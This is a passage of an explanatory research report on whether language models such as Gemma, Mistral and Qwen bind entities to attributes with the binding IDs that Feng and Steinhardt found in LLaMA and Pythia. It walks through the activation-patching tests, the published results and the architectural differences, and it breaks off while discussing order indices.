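# Do language models beyond LLaMA and Pythia bind entities to attributes with binding IDs?

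## What does the binding-ID account claim?

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next word in a text. To answer a question about a passage, it needs some internal record of which things belong together, such as which person lives in which country or which box holds which object. Researchers call this linking *binding*. They call the person or box the *entity*, and the country or object the *attribute*. Psychologists study the same problem in people, who can see a green square next to a blue circle without mixing up the colors.

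Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do language models bind entities in context?*, proposed that Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia models bind entities to attributes with abstract tags called *binding IDs*. On their account, the model attaches the same tag to an entity and its attribute, and later uses the tag to find the attribute. Many of the models now in use come from other families, such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the French company Mistral. This report asks whether those models bind in the same way.

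### Why a list of names and countries is not enough

To answer "Which country does Bob live in?" after reading "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", a model needs to represent which name goes with which country. A record that Alice, Bob, France and Thailand appeared is not enough, because "Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France." contains the same four items but changes the answer to France. There are *n*! ways to pair *n* names with *n* countries, so three of each allow six pairings.

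A model's *weights*, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed afterwards, can hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because that fact appears repeatedly in the training text. But where this particular Alice lives appears only in the passage, so the model has to hold that pairing in its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. Feng and Steinhardt's main task requires both kinds of information. Alice lives "in the capital city of France", and the model has to name the city, so it must match Alice to France before it can produce Paris. In the examples below, the model has to name only the country, which avoids the second step.

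### Inside the model

A model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*. At every token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as

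$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream midway through the layer, after the attention step. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, while attention moves information from one position to another. Because the layers add to the stream, one vector can hold several things at once, for example the meaning of "France" and a tag.

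Attention happens in parallel units called *heads*. Each head turns the vector at every position into three shorter vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It takes the dot products of the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. Then it adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the querying position. To answer the question about Bob, some head presumably has to put its weight on "Thailand" and not on "France". A shared tag would give the query and key something to match on, since the words "Bob" and "Thailand" have nothing in common.

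Information in these models also flows only forward through the text, so the activations at "Alice" cannot contain anything about France, which comes later. If the two share a tag, the tag at "Alice" therefore cannot depend on which country follows.

LLaMA and Pythia handle word order with *rotary position embeddings*. At every layer the model rotates each query and each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the match between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is

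$$(R_m W_q x_m)^\top (R_n W_k x_n)$$

Here $x_m$ and $x_n$ are the vectors in the residual stream, $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the weights that produce the query and the key, and $R_m$ and $R_n$ are the rotations. The rotations are applied only when the head compares the query with the key, so they are not part of the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore replace $R_n$ with the rotation for another position, which changes the token's apparent position but not its vector $x_n$.

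The main tool for testing such claims is *activation patching*, which means replacing an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run and checking how the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including interchange intervention and causal tracing. In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, inserting the activation from the Eiffel Tower run at one layer and one position. If the output moves toward "Paris", that activation carried the information that separates the two answers.

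Normally, a change at "France" would affect every later token, including "Bob" and "Thailand". Feng and Steinhardt prevent this by holding the rest of the passage's activations fixed, so the change can affect only how the model processes the question. They therefore test how the finished activations store the pairs, not how the model produces those activations.

If a small classifier (a *probe*) can be trained to read the tag from the activations, that is a reason to run the intervention, but it can't replace it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports examples of this and of the reverse in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers,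 patching changed the answer, although probes found little there.

### The account in four steps

We number the pairs from zero, so Alice and France are pair 0 and Bob and Thailand are pair 1. Feng and Steinhardt's account is as follows.

1. For each pair the model forms an abstract ID, which does not depend on who or what is in the pair. One can write the IDs as 0, 1 and so on.
2. The activations at the entity encode the entity and the pair's ID.
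3. The activations at the attribute encode the attribute and the same ID.
4. When a question names an entity, the model retrieves the attribute that has the same ID.

The binding-ID account also relies heavily on the condition that nothing else in those activations affects the answer. The activations for "France" may well contain other information about the surrounding sentence, but on this account that information doesn't affect the model's answer.

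Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, split the fourth step into two lookups. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the last word is the query, the model first looks up Bob's ID, then uses the ID to look up "tall". The account does not specify which parts of the network perform either lookup, and Feng and Steinhardt only speculate that certain attention heads compare the IDs. The account also leaves open what an ID consists of. The numbers 0 and 1 follow the order of mention, but the model's own IDs may not record that order.

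Let $Z_{E_k}$ be the activations across all layers at the entity of pair $k$, and $Z_{A_k}$ those at the attribute. (Feng and Steinhardt also found entity information at the following token, so their $Z_{E_k}$ covers both tokens.) According to the account, there are two *binding functions*, $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ for an entity $e$ and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ for an attribute $a$. If an experimenter replaced $Z_{E_k}$ with $\Gamma_E(e,k)$, the model would answer as if $e$ were the entity in pair $k$. The same holds for attributes. In the example, the four sets of activations that matter are $\Gamma_E(\text{Alice},0)$, $\Gamma_A(\text{France},0)$, $\Gamma_E(\text{Bob},1)$ and $\Gamma_A(\text{Thailand},1)$.

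So far the functions could combine content and ID in any way at all. The further hypothesis is that they simply add them:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The *content vector* $f$ depends only on the word, and the *binding vector* $b$ depends only on the ID. Entities and attributes have separate binding vectors, and $b_E(0)$ need not resemble $b_A(0)$. The model treats an entity and an attribute as a match when they share an ID.

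Nobody can measure $b_A(0)$ alone, because one could add any constant vector to all the $b_A$ and subtract it from all the $f_A$ without changing a single activation. The differences are measurable:

$$\Delta_A(k) = b_A(k) - b_A(0)$$

Feng and Steinhardt estimate $\Delta_A(1)$ by subtracting the activations at the first attribute from those at the second and averaging over 500 samples. Countries appear at random in both positions, so the content vectors cancel on average, leaving the difference between the binding vectors. They estimate $\Delta_E(1)$ for entities in the same way.

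### Three predictions, worked through by hand

**Factorizability.** If an activation holds only a content and an ID, one can replace it without changing the rest. Suppose the model reads a second passage, "Carol lives in Italy. Dave lives in Japan." Italy belongs to the first pair, so its activations are $\Gamma_A(\text{Italy},0)$. If these replace France's activations in the first passage, Alice still has ID 0, but the attribute with ID 0 is now Italy, so the model should place Alice in Italy and Bob still in Thailand. Similarly, if Carol's activations replace those of the entity Alice, the model should answer France when asked about Carol and find no match when asked about Alice.

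This prediction would fail if the activations at "France" stored the whole pair, "Alice with France", instead of a country and a tag. Italy's activations would then carry "Carol with Italy" with them, and a question about Alice would have no match. Feng and Steinhardt call this alternative *direct binding* and found it in one multiple-choice task.

**Position independence.** A model that paired each name with the nearest country in the text would also pass the test with Italy, since Italy's activations land in the slot beside Alice. To rule this out, the experimenter uses the rotary embeddings to swap the positions of "France" and "Thailand" after the model has processed them. A model that paired by nearness would now match Alice with Thailand. The binding-ID account predicts that Alice will still be matched with France, because the tags travel with the activations.

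Position independence rules out retrieval by token position, but not by order of mention. An ID could record that France was the first country mentioned, and the prediction would still hold, because the model would have written that record into the residual stream before the experimenter moved anything.

**Additivity.** If the tag is a separate term in a sum, simple arithmetic can change it and leave the content alone. Add $\Delta_A(1)$ to France's activations:

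$$f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) + \big(b_A(1) - b_A(0)\big) = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1)$$

France now has ID 1. Subtracting $\Delta_A(1)$ from Thailand's activations gives Thailand ID 0. This *mean intervention* should reverse the answers, so that the model places Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping the IDs of the two names instead should also reverse the answers. Doing both swaps at once should restore the original answers, since Alice and France then share ID 1, and Bob and Thailand share ID 0.

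| Change to the activations | Alice's country | Bob's country |
|---|---|---|
| None | France | Thailand |
| Italy's activations replace France's | Italy | Thailand |
| France and Thailand trade token positions | France | Thailand |
| France and Thailand trade binding vectors | Thailand | France |
| Alice and Bob trade binding vectors | Thailand | France |
| Names and countries both trade binding vectors | France | Thailand |

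The third and fourth rows both describe swaps between the two countries. The account predicts that swapping the whole activations leaves the model's answers unchanged, whereas swapping only the tags changes them. A model that relied on token position alone would show the reverse pattern.

A reversal is also much better evidence than a drop in accuracy. Almost any large disturbance can damage a model, but a damaged model guessing between two countries is still right about half the time. Swapping the tags should push accuracy toward zero. As a control, the experimenter can add random vectors of the same length, which should not change the answers.

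With three pairs, shifting the entities' IDs should give different answers from shifting the attributes' IDs. If every entity's ID moves up by one, with the last going back to 0, the first entity should get the second attribute. If the attributes' IDs shift in the same way instead, the first attribute should go to the second entity, which is the opposite rotation. With two pairs, both shifts produce the same swap, which is why both exchanges in the table give the same answers.

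Factorizability and position independence are more central to the account than additivity. Feng and Steinhardt argue informally, for two pairs, that these two properties together are enough to establish binding IDs. Factorizability lets us define the binding functions, since $\Gamma_E(\text{Alice},0)$ can be taken from the activations at "Alice" in any passage that mentions Alice first. Position independence then lets us rearrange these activations freely, so only the IDs can determine which entity is paired with which attribute. Additivity is the further claim that the model combines content and ID by adding them. If a mean intervention fails in a new model, the model may have no binding IDs, or it may have binding IDs that it combines with content in a way other than simple addition.

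### What "the same mechanism" could mean

A report that Gemma or Qwen has the same mechanism as LLaMA could mean at least three things. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish between the information that networks represent, the computational steps they follow, and the individual components that carry out those steps. They also point out that sameness at any of these levels is usually a matter of degree.

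Another model would have *the same kind of representation* if its activations also split into a content and a tag. As Barez and colleagues explain, nothing in a transformer's residual stream singles out particular axes, so two models can store the same structure along quite different directions. Researchers therefore can't expect a binding vector from LLaMA to do anything in Gemma, and they need to estimate the difference vectors separately for each model.

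*The same causal role* is a stronger claim. It means that the answers follow the tags in the way the table sets out, and showing this requires interventions. The tags can evidently play this role without attention heads. Li and Webb trained two small networks from scratch on sequences like the one about Alice and Bob, with arbitrary tokens in place of words. One was a standard transformer, and the other had only MLP layers and no attention. Exchanging the binding IDs switched the answer in 100% of cases in both networks. How the MLP implements the tags is still an open question.

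*The same arrangement of attention heads* means that corresponding heads, connected in corresponding ways, perform the task. Researchers call such a set of components a *circuit*. This is the most demanding sense, and it is a poor test of the binding-ID account because the account does not specify a circuit. Circuits can change even within one model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined Pythia models at different points in training on a related task, completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The roles of individual heads changed during training, while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

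The way researchers search for circuits can make them look different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits looked different, but in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of their performance. If two teams find different binding heads in Gemma and Llama, that alone is weak evidence that the models bind differently.

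Still, model families can differ in how they solve the same task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compared Pythia with OpenAI's older GPT-2 models on the same task with John and Mary. Earlier studies had reported a different circuit in GPT-2. The paper used a score that approaches 1 when two models' internal representations give no sign of different algorithms. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. Both families can complete the sentence about John and Mary, so a correct answer from Gemma or Qwen about where Bob lives doesn't show how the model found it.

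## What did the LLaMA and Pythia tests show, and have they been repeated elsewhere?

In LLaMA, the binding-ID account passed almost every test that Feng and Steinhardt ran. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of those tests on a text-only Gemma, Mistral or Qwen model. Several teams have run related experiments on Gemma and Qwen, but they changed either different activations or the same ones in a different way, so their successes are not replications.

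### Scoring the answers

Most of the tests used the task about capital cities and LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion weights. In the basic version, each passage pairs two people with two countries, and every name and country is a single token. Feng and Steinhardt sampled 100 passages for each test, asked the model about every person, and recorded the log probability it gave each city.

For some tests they report the log probabilities themselves. For the others they report *median-calibrated accuracy*, which corrects for a general preference for one of the cities. Let $\Phi_k(A_l)$ be the log probability of the city that goes with attribute $l$ when the question names entity $k$, and let $m(A_l)$ be its median over all passages and questions. The adjusted score is

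$$\tilde\Phi_k(A_l) = \Phi_k(A_l) - m(A_l)$$

and an answer counts as correct if the right city has the highest adjusted score among the cities that fit the passage.

Suppose a question about Alice gives Paris a score of −1.2 and Bangkok −1.0, a question about Bob gives Paris −2.0 and Bangkok −0.5, and every other passage follows the same pattern. Bangkok always scores higher, so plain accuracy is 50%. The median scores are −1.6 for Paris and −0.75 for Bangkok. Subtracting each city's median gives Paris 0.4 and Bangkok −0.25 when the question is about Alice, and Paris −0.4 and Bangkok 0.25 when it is about Bob, so calibrated accuracy is 100%.

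This correction makes sense for testing whether the activations contain the pairs, because a constant preference for Bangkok doesn't depend on who lives there. But a model with a calibrated accuracy of 100% might still give the wrong city when asked. The measure also compares only the candidate cities, so the model's most likely next word could be something else.

### Replacing and moving activations

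To test factorizability, Feng and Steinhardt took two passages, each linking two people (entities) to two countries (attributes), and copied the activations of a person, a country, both or neither from one passage into the other. Then they asked about all four people. When they replaced only the first country, the answer for the first person changed to the new country's capital and the answer for the second person stayed the same. When they also replaced the first person, asking about the new person produced the new capital, and asking about the replaced person produced a roughly even spread over the four cities.

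That even spread indicates that the words around "Alice" store little that the model can use to tell where she lives. The rest of the passage kept its original activations, so if those words had also stored where Alice lives, the model could still have answered Paris.

The result also held when the passage listed both names before both countries ("Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively"), and for passages about colored shapes and about foods that people like. It held only partly for a task in which the model has to infer a person's occupation from a sentence of biography. Replacing the person worked, but replacing the biography did not, because the experiment replaced only the biography's first token. This failure therefore tells us little about whether the binding-ID account is right.

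To test position independence, the researchers used the rotary embeddings to move the two names past each other one token at a time, until they had swapped positions. They did the same with the two countries. Fully swapping the names had almost no effect and swapping the countries had only a small one, which is consistent with the binding ID account.

The small difference was part of a steady trend in which a capital became more probable the later its country seemed to be in the passage, whichever person the question named. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a bias, not as evidence that position encodes the pairs. Rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens, so a country nearer the question has a general advantage.

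Feng and Steinhardt argue that the drift can be ignored because it can be removed without knowing the right answers. One way is to average each city's score over the two questions and subtract the average. Another is to give every country the same apparent position. Neither correction contains any information about who lives where, so if the corrected answers are right, that information must have come from the activations. This argument seems right about binding, but the drift still affects the model's output and could determine which city the model names when two have similar scores. Feng and Steinhardt did not try to predict the size of the drift.

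### Exchanging the tags

The mean interventions gave the most impressive results. Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the IDs of the countries, the names or both, and measured accuracy against the original passage, so accuracy near zero means a full reversal. They also ran a harder version on LLaMA-65b, adding sentences such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asking which color Elizabeth likes, so the model needs an extra reasoning step after it finds the country.

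| IDs exchanged | LLaMA-30b, capitals (first / second person) | LLaMA-65b, extra step (first / second person) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.79 |
| Countries | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
| Names | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.26 |
| Names and countries | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.77 |

On LLaMA-30b, adding random vectors of the same length left accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00, so the reversal depends on the added vector's direction and not just its length.

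The results for the harder task look weaker but fit the account about as well. For the first person, the model picked the right one of two colors 73% of the time, so a perfect exchange should swap its right and wrong answers and leave it 27% accurate. The observed accuracies were 24% and 25%. For the second person, they were 26% and 28%, where a perfect exchange predicts 21%.

The method also works when three things belong together, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." The experimenter can hold any one of the name, country and hobby fixed, ask about another, and have the model supply the third, which makes six versions of the task. In all six, accuracy started at 1.00, fell to at most 0.03 after a one-sided exchange, and returned to at least 0.99 after a two-sided one. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that accuracy was better here than in the capitals task because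 the model only has to copy a word from the passage rather than look up a capital.

However, the difference vector contains everything that systematically distinguishes the second slot from the first. This could be an arbitrary label or a record that one country came second. The mean intervention works equally well in either case, so we can't use it to determine what the ID consists of.

### Which vectors can serve as tags

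If the IDs are vectors, one can ask whether the model recognizes only a few particular ones. Feng and Steinhardt examined this in LLaMA-13b, choosing the smaller model to save computation. They first gave both pairs the same ID by subtracting the difference vectors from the second pair, which reduced accuracy to chance. Then they added a new vector to each pair, with one component for the entity and one for the attribute. For pair $i$ the new vector was

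$$v_i = \eta_i\,\Delta(1) + \nu_i\,\Delta(2)$$

where $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$ are difference vectors from passages with three pairs, and $\eta_i$ and $\nu_i$ are numbers the experimenter chooses.

They kept $v_0$ fixed and moved $v_1$ around the plane. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two vectors were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart, even at points well outside the triangle formed by the three original IDs and with negative coefficients. So LLaMA-13b can distinguish two pairs using vectors other than its usual IDs, as long as those vectors lie in the same plane and are far enough apart.

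The vectors also work across tasks. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt used passages about capitals, each with three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. They erased the IDs as before and put in difference vectors from another task.

| Source of the vectors | Calibrated accuracy | Mean log probability of the right city |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals (same task) | 0.88 | −1.01 |
| Names listed before countries (PARALLEL) | 0.87 | −1.07 |
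| Foods | 0.80 | −1.21 |
| Colored shapes | 0.71 | −1.18 |
| Biographies (BIOS) | 0.47 | −1.64 |
| None (IDs erased) | 0.30 | −1.86 |
| Random directions | 0.31 | −2.15 |

The 0.87 from PARALLEL is the most informative result, because in that task a name and its country are not next to each other. There is also no obvious reason why a vector that only marked "belongs to the second sentence" would transfer to PARALLEL, which puts everything in one sentence. The low figure for biographies is less surprising, because each biography spans many tokens and a vector from one token is probably a poor estimate of the attribute's ID.

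Calibrated accuracy can be much higher than the probability that the model would name the right city. In the condition with 88% calibrated accuracy, the mean log probability in the last column is −1.01, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 36% for the right city. The vectors clearly help, since the typical probability is about 16% with the IDs erased.

Finally, Feng and Steinhardt tried mean interventions on Pythia and LLaMA models of several sizes. They left out LLaMA-65b because it would have needed too much computation. They used three pairs and rotated the IDs by one place in each direction. The answers followed the rotation more closely in larger models, and only the larger models showed binding IDs. The other tests used only LLaMA models, so the evidence for Pythia is narrower.

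### A task without binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task where their account fails. The prompt lists two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a movie review, and the model has to answer with the letter of the right option. Because the options come first, the model has to link each letter to its word before it processes the review. LLaMA-30b couldn't do this task, so they used Tulu-13b, a LLaMA model that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

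They prepared a second prompt with the letters swapped, "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", and copied the activations for the end of each line into the original prompt, varying how much of the line they copied. Copying just the activations at "ative", the last piece of "Negative", and at the whitespace after it was enough to switch the answers almost completely.

If the model used only binding IDs here, replacing the activations for "Negative" should change nothing, because "Negative" is the first option in both prompts and its activations would contain the same word and the same ID. Replacing them brought in the other letter, so they must contain something about the letter itself, which is direct binding. Direct binding was also possible in the capitals task, because "France" comes after "Alice" and its activations could have included the name, but LLaMA-30b didn't use it there.

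It isn't clear what causes the difference. Tulu-13b is smaller than LLaMA-30b, has had extra training, and was tested on a different kind of task. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, later studied Tulu-2-13b, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. They found a set of directions along which a name matches its own country or occupation better than somebody else's, and they showed with interventions that the model uses them. So a tuned model of the same size can have something like binding IDs, which makes extra training alone an unlikely explanation and the multiple-choice format a more likely one. Running the capitals task and the multiple-choice task on the same model would show whether the format is the cause.

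If an instruction-tuned Qwen used direct binding on multiple-choice questions, that would not show that Qwen differs from LLaMA, because a LLaMA model does the same.

### Do large models converge on one solution?

LLaMA and Pythia come from different developers, yet the larger models in both families use binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that large models may be converging on one way of representing which attributes belong to which entities, perhaps because of the properties of natural language and the networks' built-in tendencies. If so, what researchers learn about one large model would carry over to others. Two families can't support much more than speculation, and these two are fairly similar, since both are transformers with rotary embeddings trained mostly on English text from the internet.

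Li and Webb's experiments on small networks give some support to the idea that the result depends on the training data. They varied the training data for a task that used sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob". Exchanging the IDs switched the answer in only 23% of cases when the vocabulary had five tokens, but in 100% or nearly 100% with larger vocabularies. The rate fell to 44% when every token had served only as an entity or only as an attribute during training. Changing the architecture made no difference.

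These results favor convergence but not its claim about scale. A 12-layer transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, tiny by current standards, can develop binding IDs if it trains only on the binding task. Large models may show binding IDs more clearly because they have learned more from mixed text rather than because binding IDs need a large network. But an artificial task with one right strategy may push any network toward that strategy, and ordinary text might not.

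*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measured how many pairs a model can hold before its recall collapses. In the Pythia family, this number stayed between three and six from 410 million to 12 billion weights, a 29-fold increase in size. So although interventions on binding IDs become more effective in larger Pythia models, the number of pairs the models can handle barely changes. Qwen2.5-3B, though much smaller than the largest Pythia, reached the highest value the test could measure. Differences in training between Pythia and Qwen apparently affect capacity more than size does. The test looked only at answers, so it is unknown whether Qwen's advantage comes from better binding IDs or from something else.

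### The record on Mistral, Gemma and Qwen

No one appears to have published a rerun of the factorizability test, the position test or the mean interventions on Mistral. The two broadest related studies, Zhou's and *Mixing Mechanisms*, don't include a Mistral model either. Any claim that Mistral uses binding IDs is therefore an extrapolation from other model families.

No one has rerun the tests on Gemma either, but Zhou (2026) ran a partial test in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*. Zhou gave Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". Zhou recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt for questions about the first person and for questions about the second, averaged the difference over many lists, and added this average to the activation for a question about Petra in a new list. If the added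 vector means "look at the second fact", the model should answer "amaranth".

This method resembles a mean intervention. Across all changes between the four facts, Qwen gave the intended answer 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%. Random vectors almost never produced it. For comparison, Zhou also replaced the activation with the one the same model computes when it is actually asked about the other person, which produced the intended answer in 92% to 97% of cases.

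But the binding-ID account is about what the model stores at "Freya" and "amaranth", and Zhou didn't change the activations there, only the one produced by reading the question. The result shows that Gemma and Qwen have a movable pointer to a fact, but it doesn't show whether the name and the food carry matching tags that the pointer uses.

The percentages are not comparable with the 2023 ones either. Zhou counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote out exactly the right food, with three wrong foods available, and changed one activation at one layer. Feng and Steinhardt used calibrated accuracy, usually with two candidates, and changed the activations at every layer. Gemma's 54% therefore doesn't show that its bindings are weaker than those of LLaMA-30b. Comparing the numbers directly would also make Llama look like the family least likely to have binding IDs, even though the evidence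 for them comes largely from older Llama models.

Zhou ran the same test on other sizes of Qwen2.5, and success did not rise steadily with size. It was 72.0% at 1.5 billion weights, 48.0% at 3 billion, 84.1% at 7 billion, 44.4% at 14 billion and 55.1% at 32 billion. Qwen3-8B reached 34.6%. Feng and Steinhardt saw a rise with scale in Pythia and LLaMA, and nobody has yet reproduced it in another family. Zhou's results don't refute that rise, because the comparison condition went up and down in much the same way.

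Other experiments on these families also intervene after the model has processed the question. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models by replacing the whole activation at the last token, and *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same code to Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3. Both study how the model finds an attribute, which the 2023 account largely does not explain.

Two studies come closer for Qwen. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), whose tests include Qwen1.5, edited activations along a direction that encodes the order of mention and thereby swapped the bindings. And Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, adapted the factorizability, position and mean-intervention tests to a model that answers questions about images. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026),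 in *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, followed their setup and list Qwen2 as the model's language component. That makes it the nearest thing to a full rerun in the Qwen family, but the model had undergone further training on images, and its entities were patches of a picture. (The "Factorization Margin" that Chakraborty and colleagues report is the gap between the log probabilities of two answers. Despite the name, it does not test factorizability.)

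### What has to change to run the tests there

Much of the 2023 procedure would work unchanged. Gemma, Mistral and Qwen all use rotary embeddings, so an experimenter can still change a token's apparent position without altering its activation. The lists of names and countries need some changes, because a word that is one token in LLaMA may be two in Qwen.

Prompt format needs more care because the LLaMA models of 2023 continued a text, while many current models use a chat format with special markers around the question. In Zhou's test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave the intended answer in 72.2% of cases with a plain prompt but only 48.0% with its chat format. Comparing Qwen in its chat format with LLaMA on plain prompts could easily make a difference in formatting look like a difference in binding. Starting with base models and plain prompts would be safer.

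**Attention windows.** In LLaMA and Pythia, every layer can attend to the whole preceding text. In the first version of Mistral 7B, each layer can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, but Mistral dropped this limit in the next version. Gemma 2 alternates between local layers, which have a window of 4,096 tokens, and global layers, which can attend to the whole preceding text. Gemma 3 has five local layers for each global one, and its local layers have a window of 1,024 tokens.

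This hardly matters for a passage about two people, since the whole prompt fits into the smallest of these windows. It would matter in a very long passage, such as one where Alice and France appear 5,000 tokens before the question in the first Mistral 7B. No layer could attend directly from the question to "France", so the information would have to travel through the tokens in between. Feng and Steinhardt's method holds those tokens' activations fixed. If the experimenter replaced France's activations with Italy's, the tokens in between would still carry information about France, and the model would probably still answer France. The test would then fail even if the model had working binding IDs. In Gemma, only the global layers could attend to the replaced activations.

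Gemma 3 also rotates its queries and keys at different speeds in the two kinds of layer, so anyone who moves a token has to use each layer's own rotation for the new position. The rotation in the global layers is much slower than in LLaMA. If Feng and Steinhardt are right that the drift in the position test comes from attention fading with distance, the drift should be smaller in models with slower rotation, so measuring it there would help test their explanation.

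In one set of Zhou's prompts, adding the vector after block 22 of Gemma-3-4B produced the intended answer in 44.3% of cases, but adding it after block 23 never did. After block 23, an activation copied from another list mostly brought the first word of that list's answer with it. So the model seems to fetch the answer in block 23, which is a global layer (counting from zero, as Zhou does). This could be a coincidence, because the prompts were short enough for a local layer to fetch the answer too. Still, anyone who patches only a few layers in Gemma should include the global ones.

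**Normalized queries and keys.** The other important change affects how an added vector influences attention. Leaving out the rotations and a constant factor, a head in LLaMA scores a token by the product $q^\top W_k x$, where $q$ is the query and $x$ is the token's vector. If the experimenter adds $\Delta$ to $x$, the score becomes

$$q^\top W_k (x+\Delta) = q^\top W_k x + q^\top W_k \Delta$$

so doubling $\Delta$ doubles the change. (This is only approximately true, since LLaMA first rescales $x$ as a whole, but a small added vector barely affects that step.)

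Gemma 3 and Qwen3 add another step. Each head divides its query and its key by their own size before comparing them. The key becomes

$$\hat k = g \odot \frac{W_k x}{\mathrm{rms}(W_k x)}$$

where rms is the root mean square of the key's entries and $g$ is a set of learned scaling factors. Adding $\Delta$ now changes the denominator as well as the numerator.

For example, a key might have two entries, $(3, 0)$, where the first holds content and the second holds the tag, and a query $(0, 1)$ might read only the tag. Without normalization, adding 4 to the tag raises the score from 0 to 4, and adding 8 raises it to 8. If the head divides the key by its length, adding 4 gives $4/5 = 0.8$, and adding 8 gives $8/\sqrt{73}$, or about 0.94, so doubling the addition raises the score by only about 0.14. The normalized content entry also shrinks from 1 to 0.6 when the experimenter adds 4, so changing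 only the tag weakens what other queries can read of the content.

Normalization does not make mean interventions fail if the activation really is the sum $f + b(0)$. Adding $b(1) - b(0)$ then yields exactly the activation the model would have produced for ID 1, so every later step gives the same result, however nonlinear it is. Normalization matters when the estimate of the difference is poor, because the error can change the size of the key and disturb the whole comparison.

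The map of the binding plane is more vulnerable because it relies on vectors that the model doesn't produce itself. In LLaMA-13b, IDs far from the usual ones worked well. Attention heads in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 normalize the length of keys, so moving two IDs further apart in the same direction might help little, and the angle between the keys could matter more than the distance. Gemma 2 has no such normalization but compresses large attention scores toward a maximum of 50, which also weakens the effect of large added vectors. Researchers who edit queries and keys directly, as some have done in Gemma to study how bindings change, have to decide whether to do so before or after these steps. Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B use neither step, so they are the easiest models for repeating the 2023 tests.

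## Is the identifier an order index, and does Qwen use it?

Feng and Steinhardt's mean interventions work equally well whether a binding ID is an arbitrary label or a record that one pair came before another. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui argued that it is a record of order. On their account, a few directions in activation space encode whether a pair came first, second or third in the text, and the model uses this *order index* (which they call the ordering ID) as the binding ID. If every box holds one object, each pair has a different position in the order, so an order index could do everything a binding ID does in Feng and Steinhardt's 2023 account.

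There is now good evidence that Qwen models use an order index when they process a question. The evidence about the tags stored in the passage is much weaker, because nearly all the experiments changed only the activations at the question.

### Walking down a list

Dai and colleagues gave the models prompts that listed seven object-box pairs, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with "Box Z contains the". For 1,000 such prompts, they recorded the activation at the final box label (here "Z").

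They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA receives no information about the order of the boxes, yet in the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly in layer 8, the first component arranged them by order of mention.

To find out whether the model uses this direction, they moved the activation for the first box along it in equal steps. If $x$ is the activation and the rows of $B$ are the first two components, the edited activation is

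$$x^* = x + \alpha B^\top (Bx + \beta v)$$

where $v$ is the size of a step along the first component, $\beta$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha$ scales the whole edit. If $c$ is the original coordinate on the first component, the new one is $(1+\alpha)c + \alpha\beta v$. With the values for Llama2-7B, $\alpha = 3$ and $v = 2.5$, that makes $4c + 7.5\beta$. So each step adds 7.5, and the edit also quadruples the original coordinate, which makes it a rougher intervention than exchanging one index for another.

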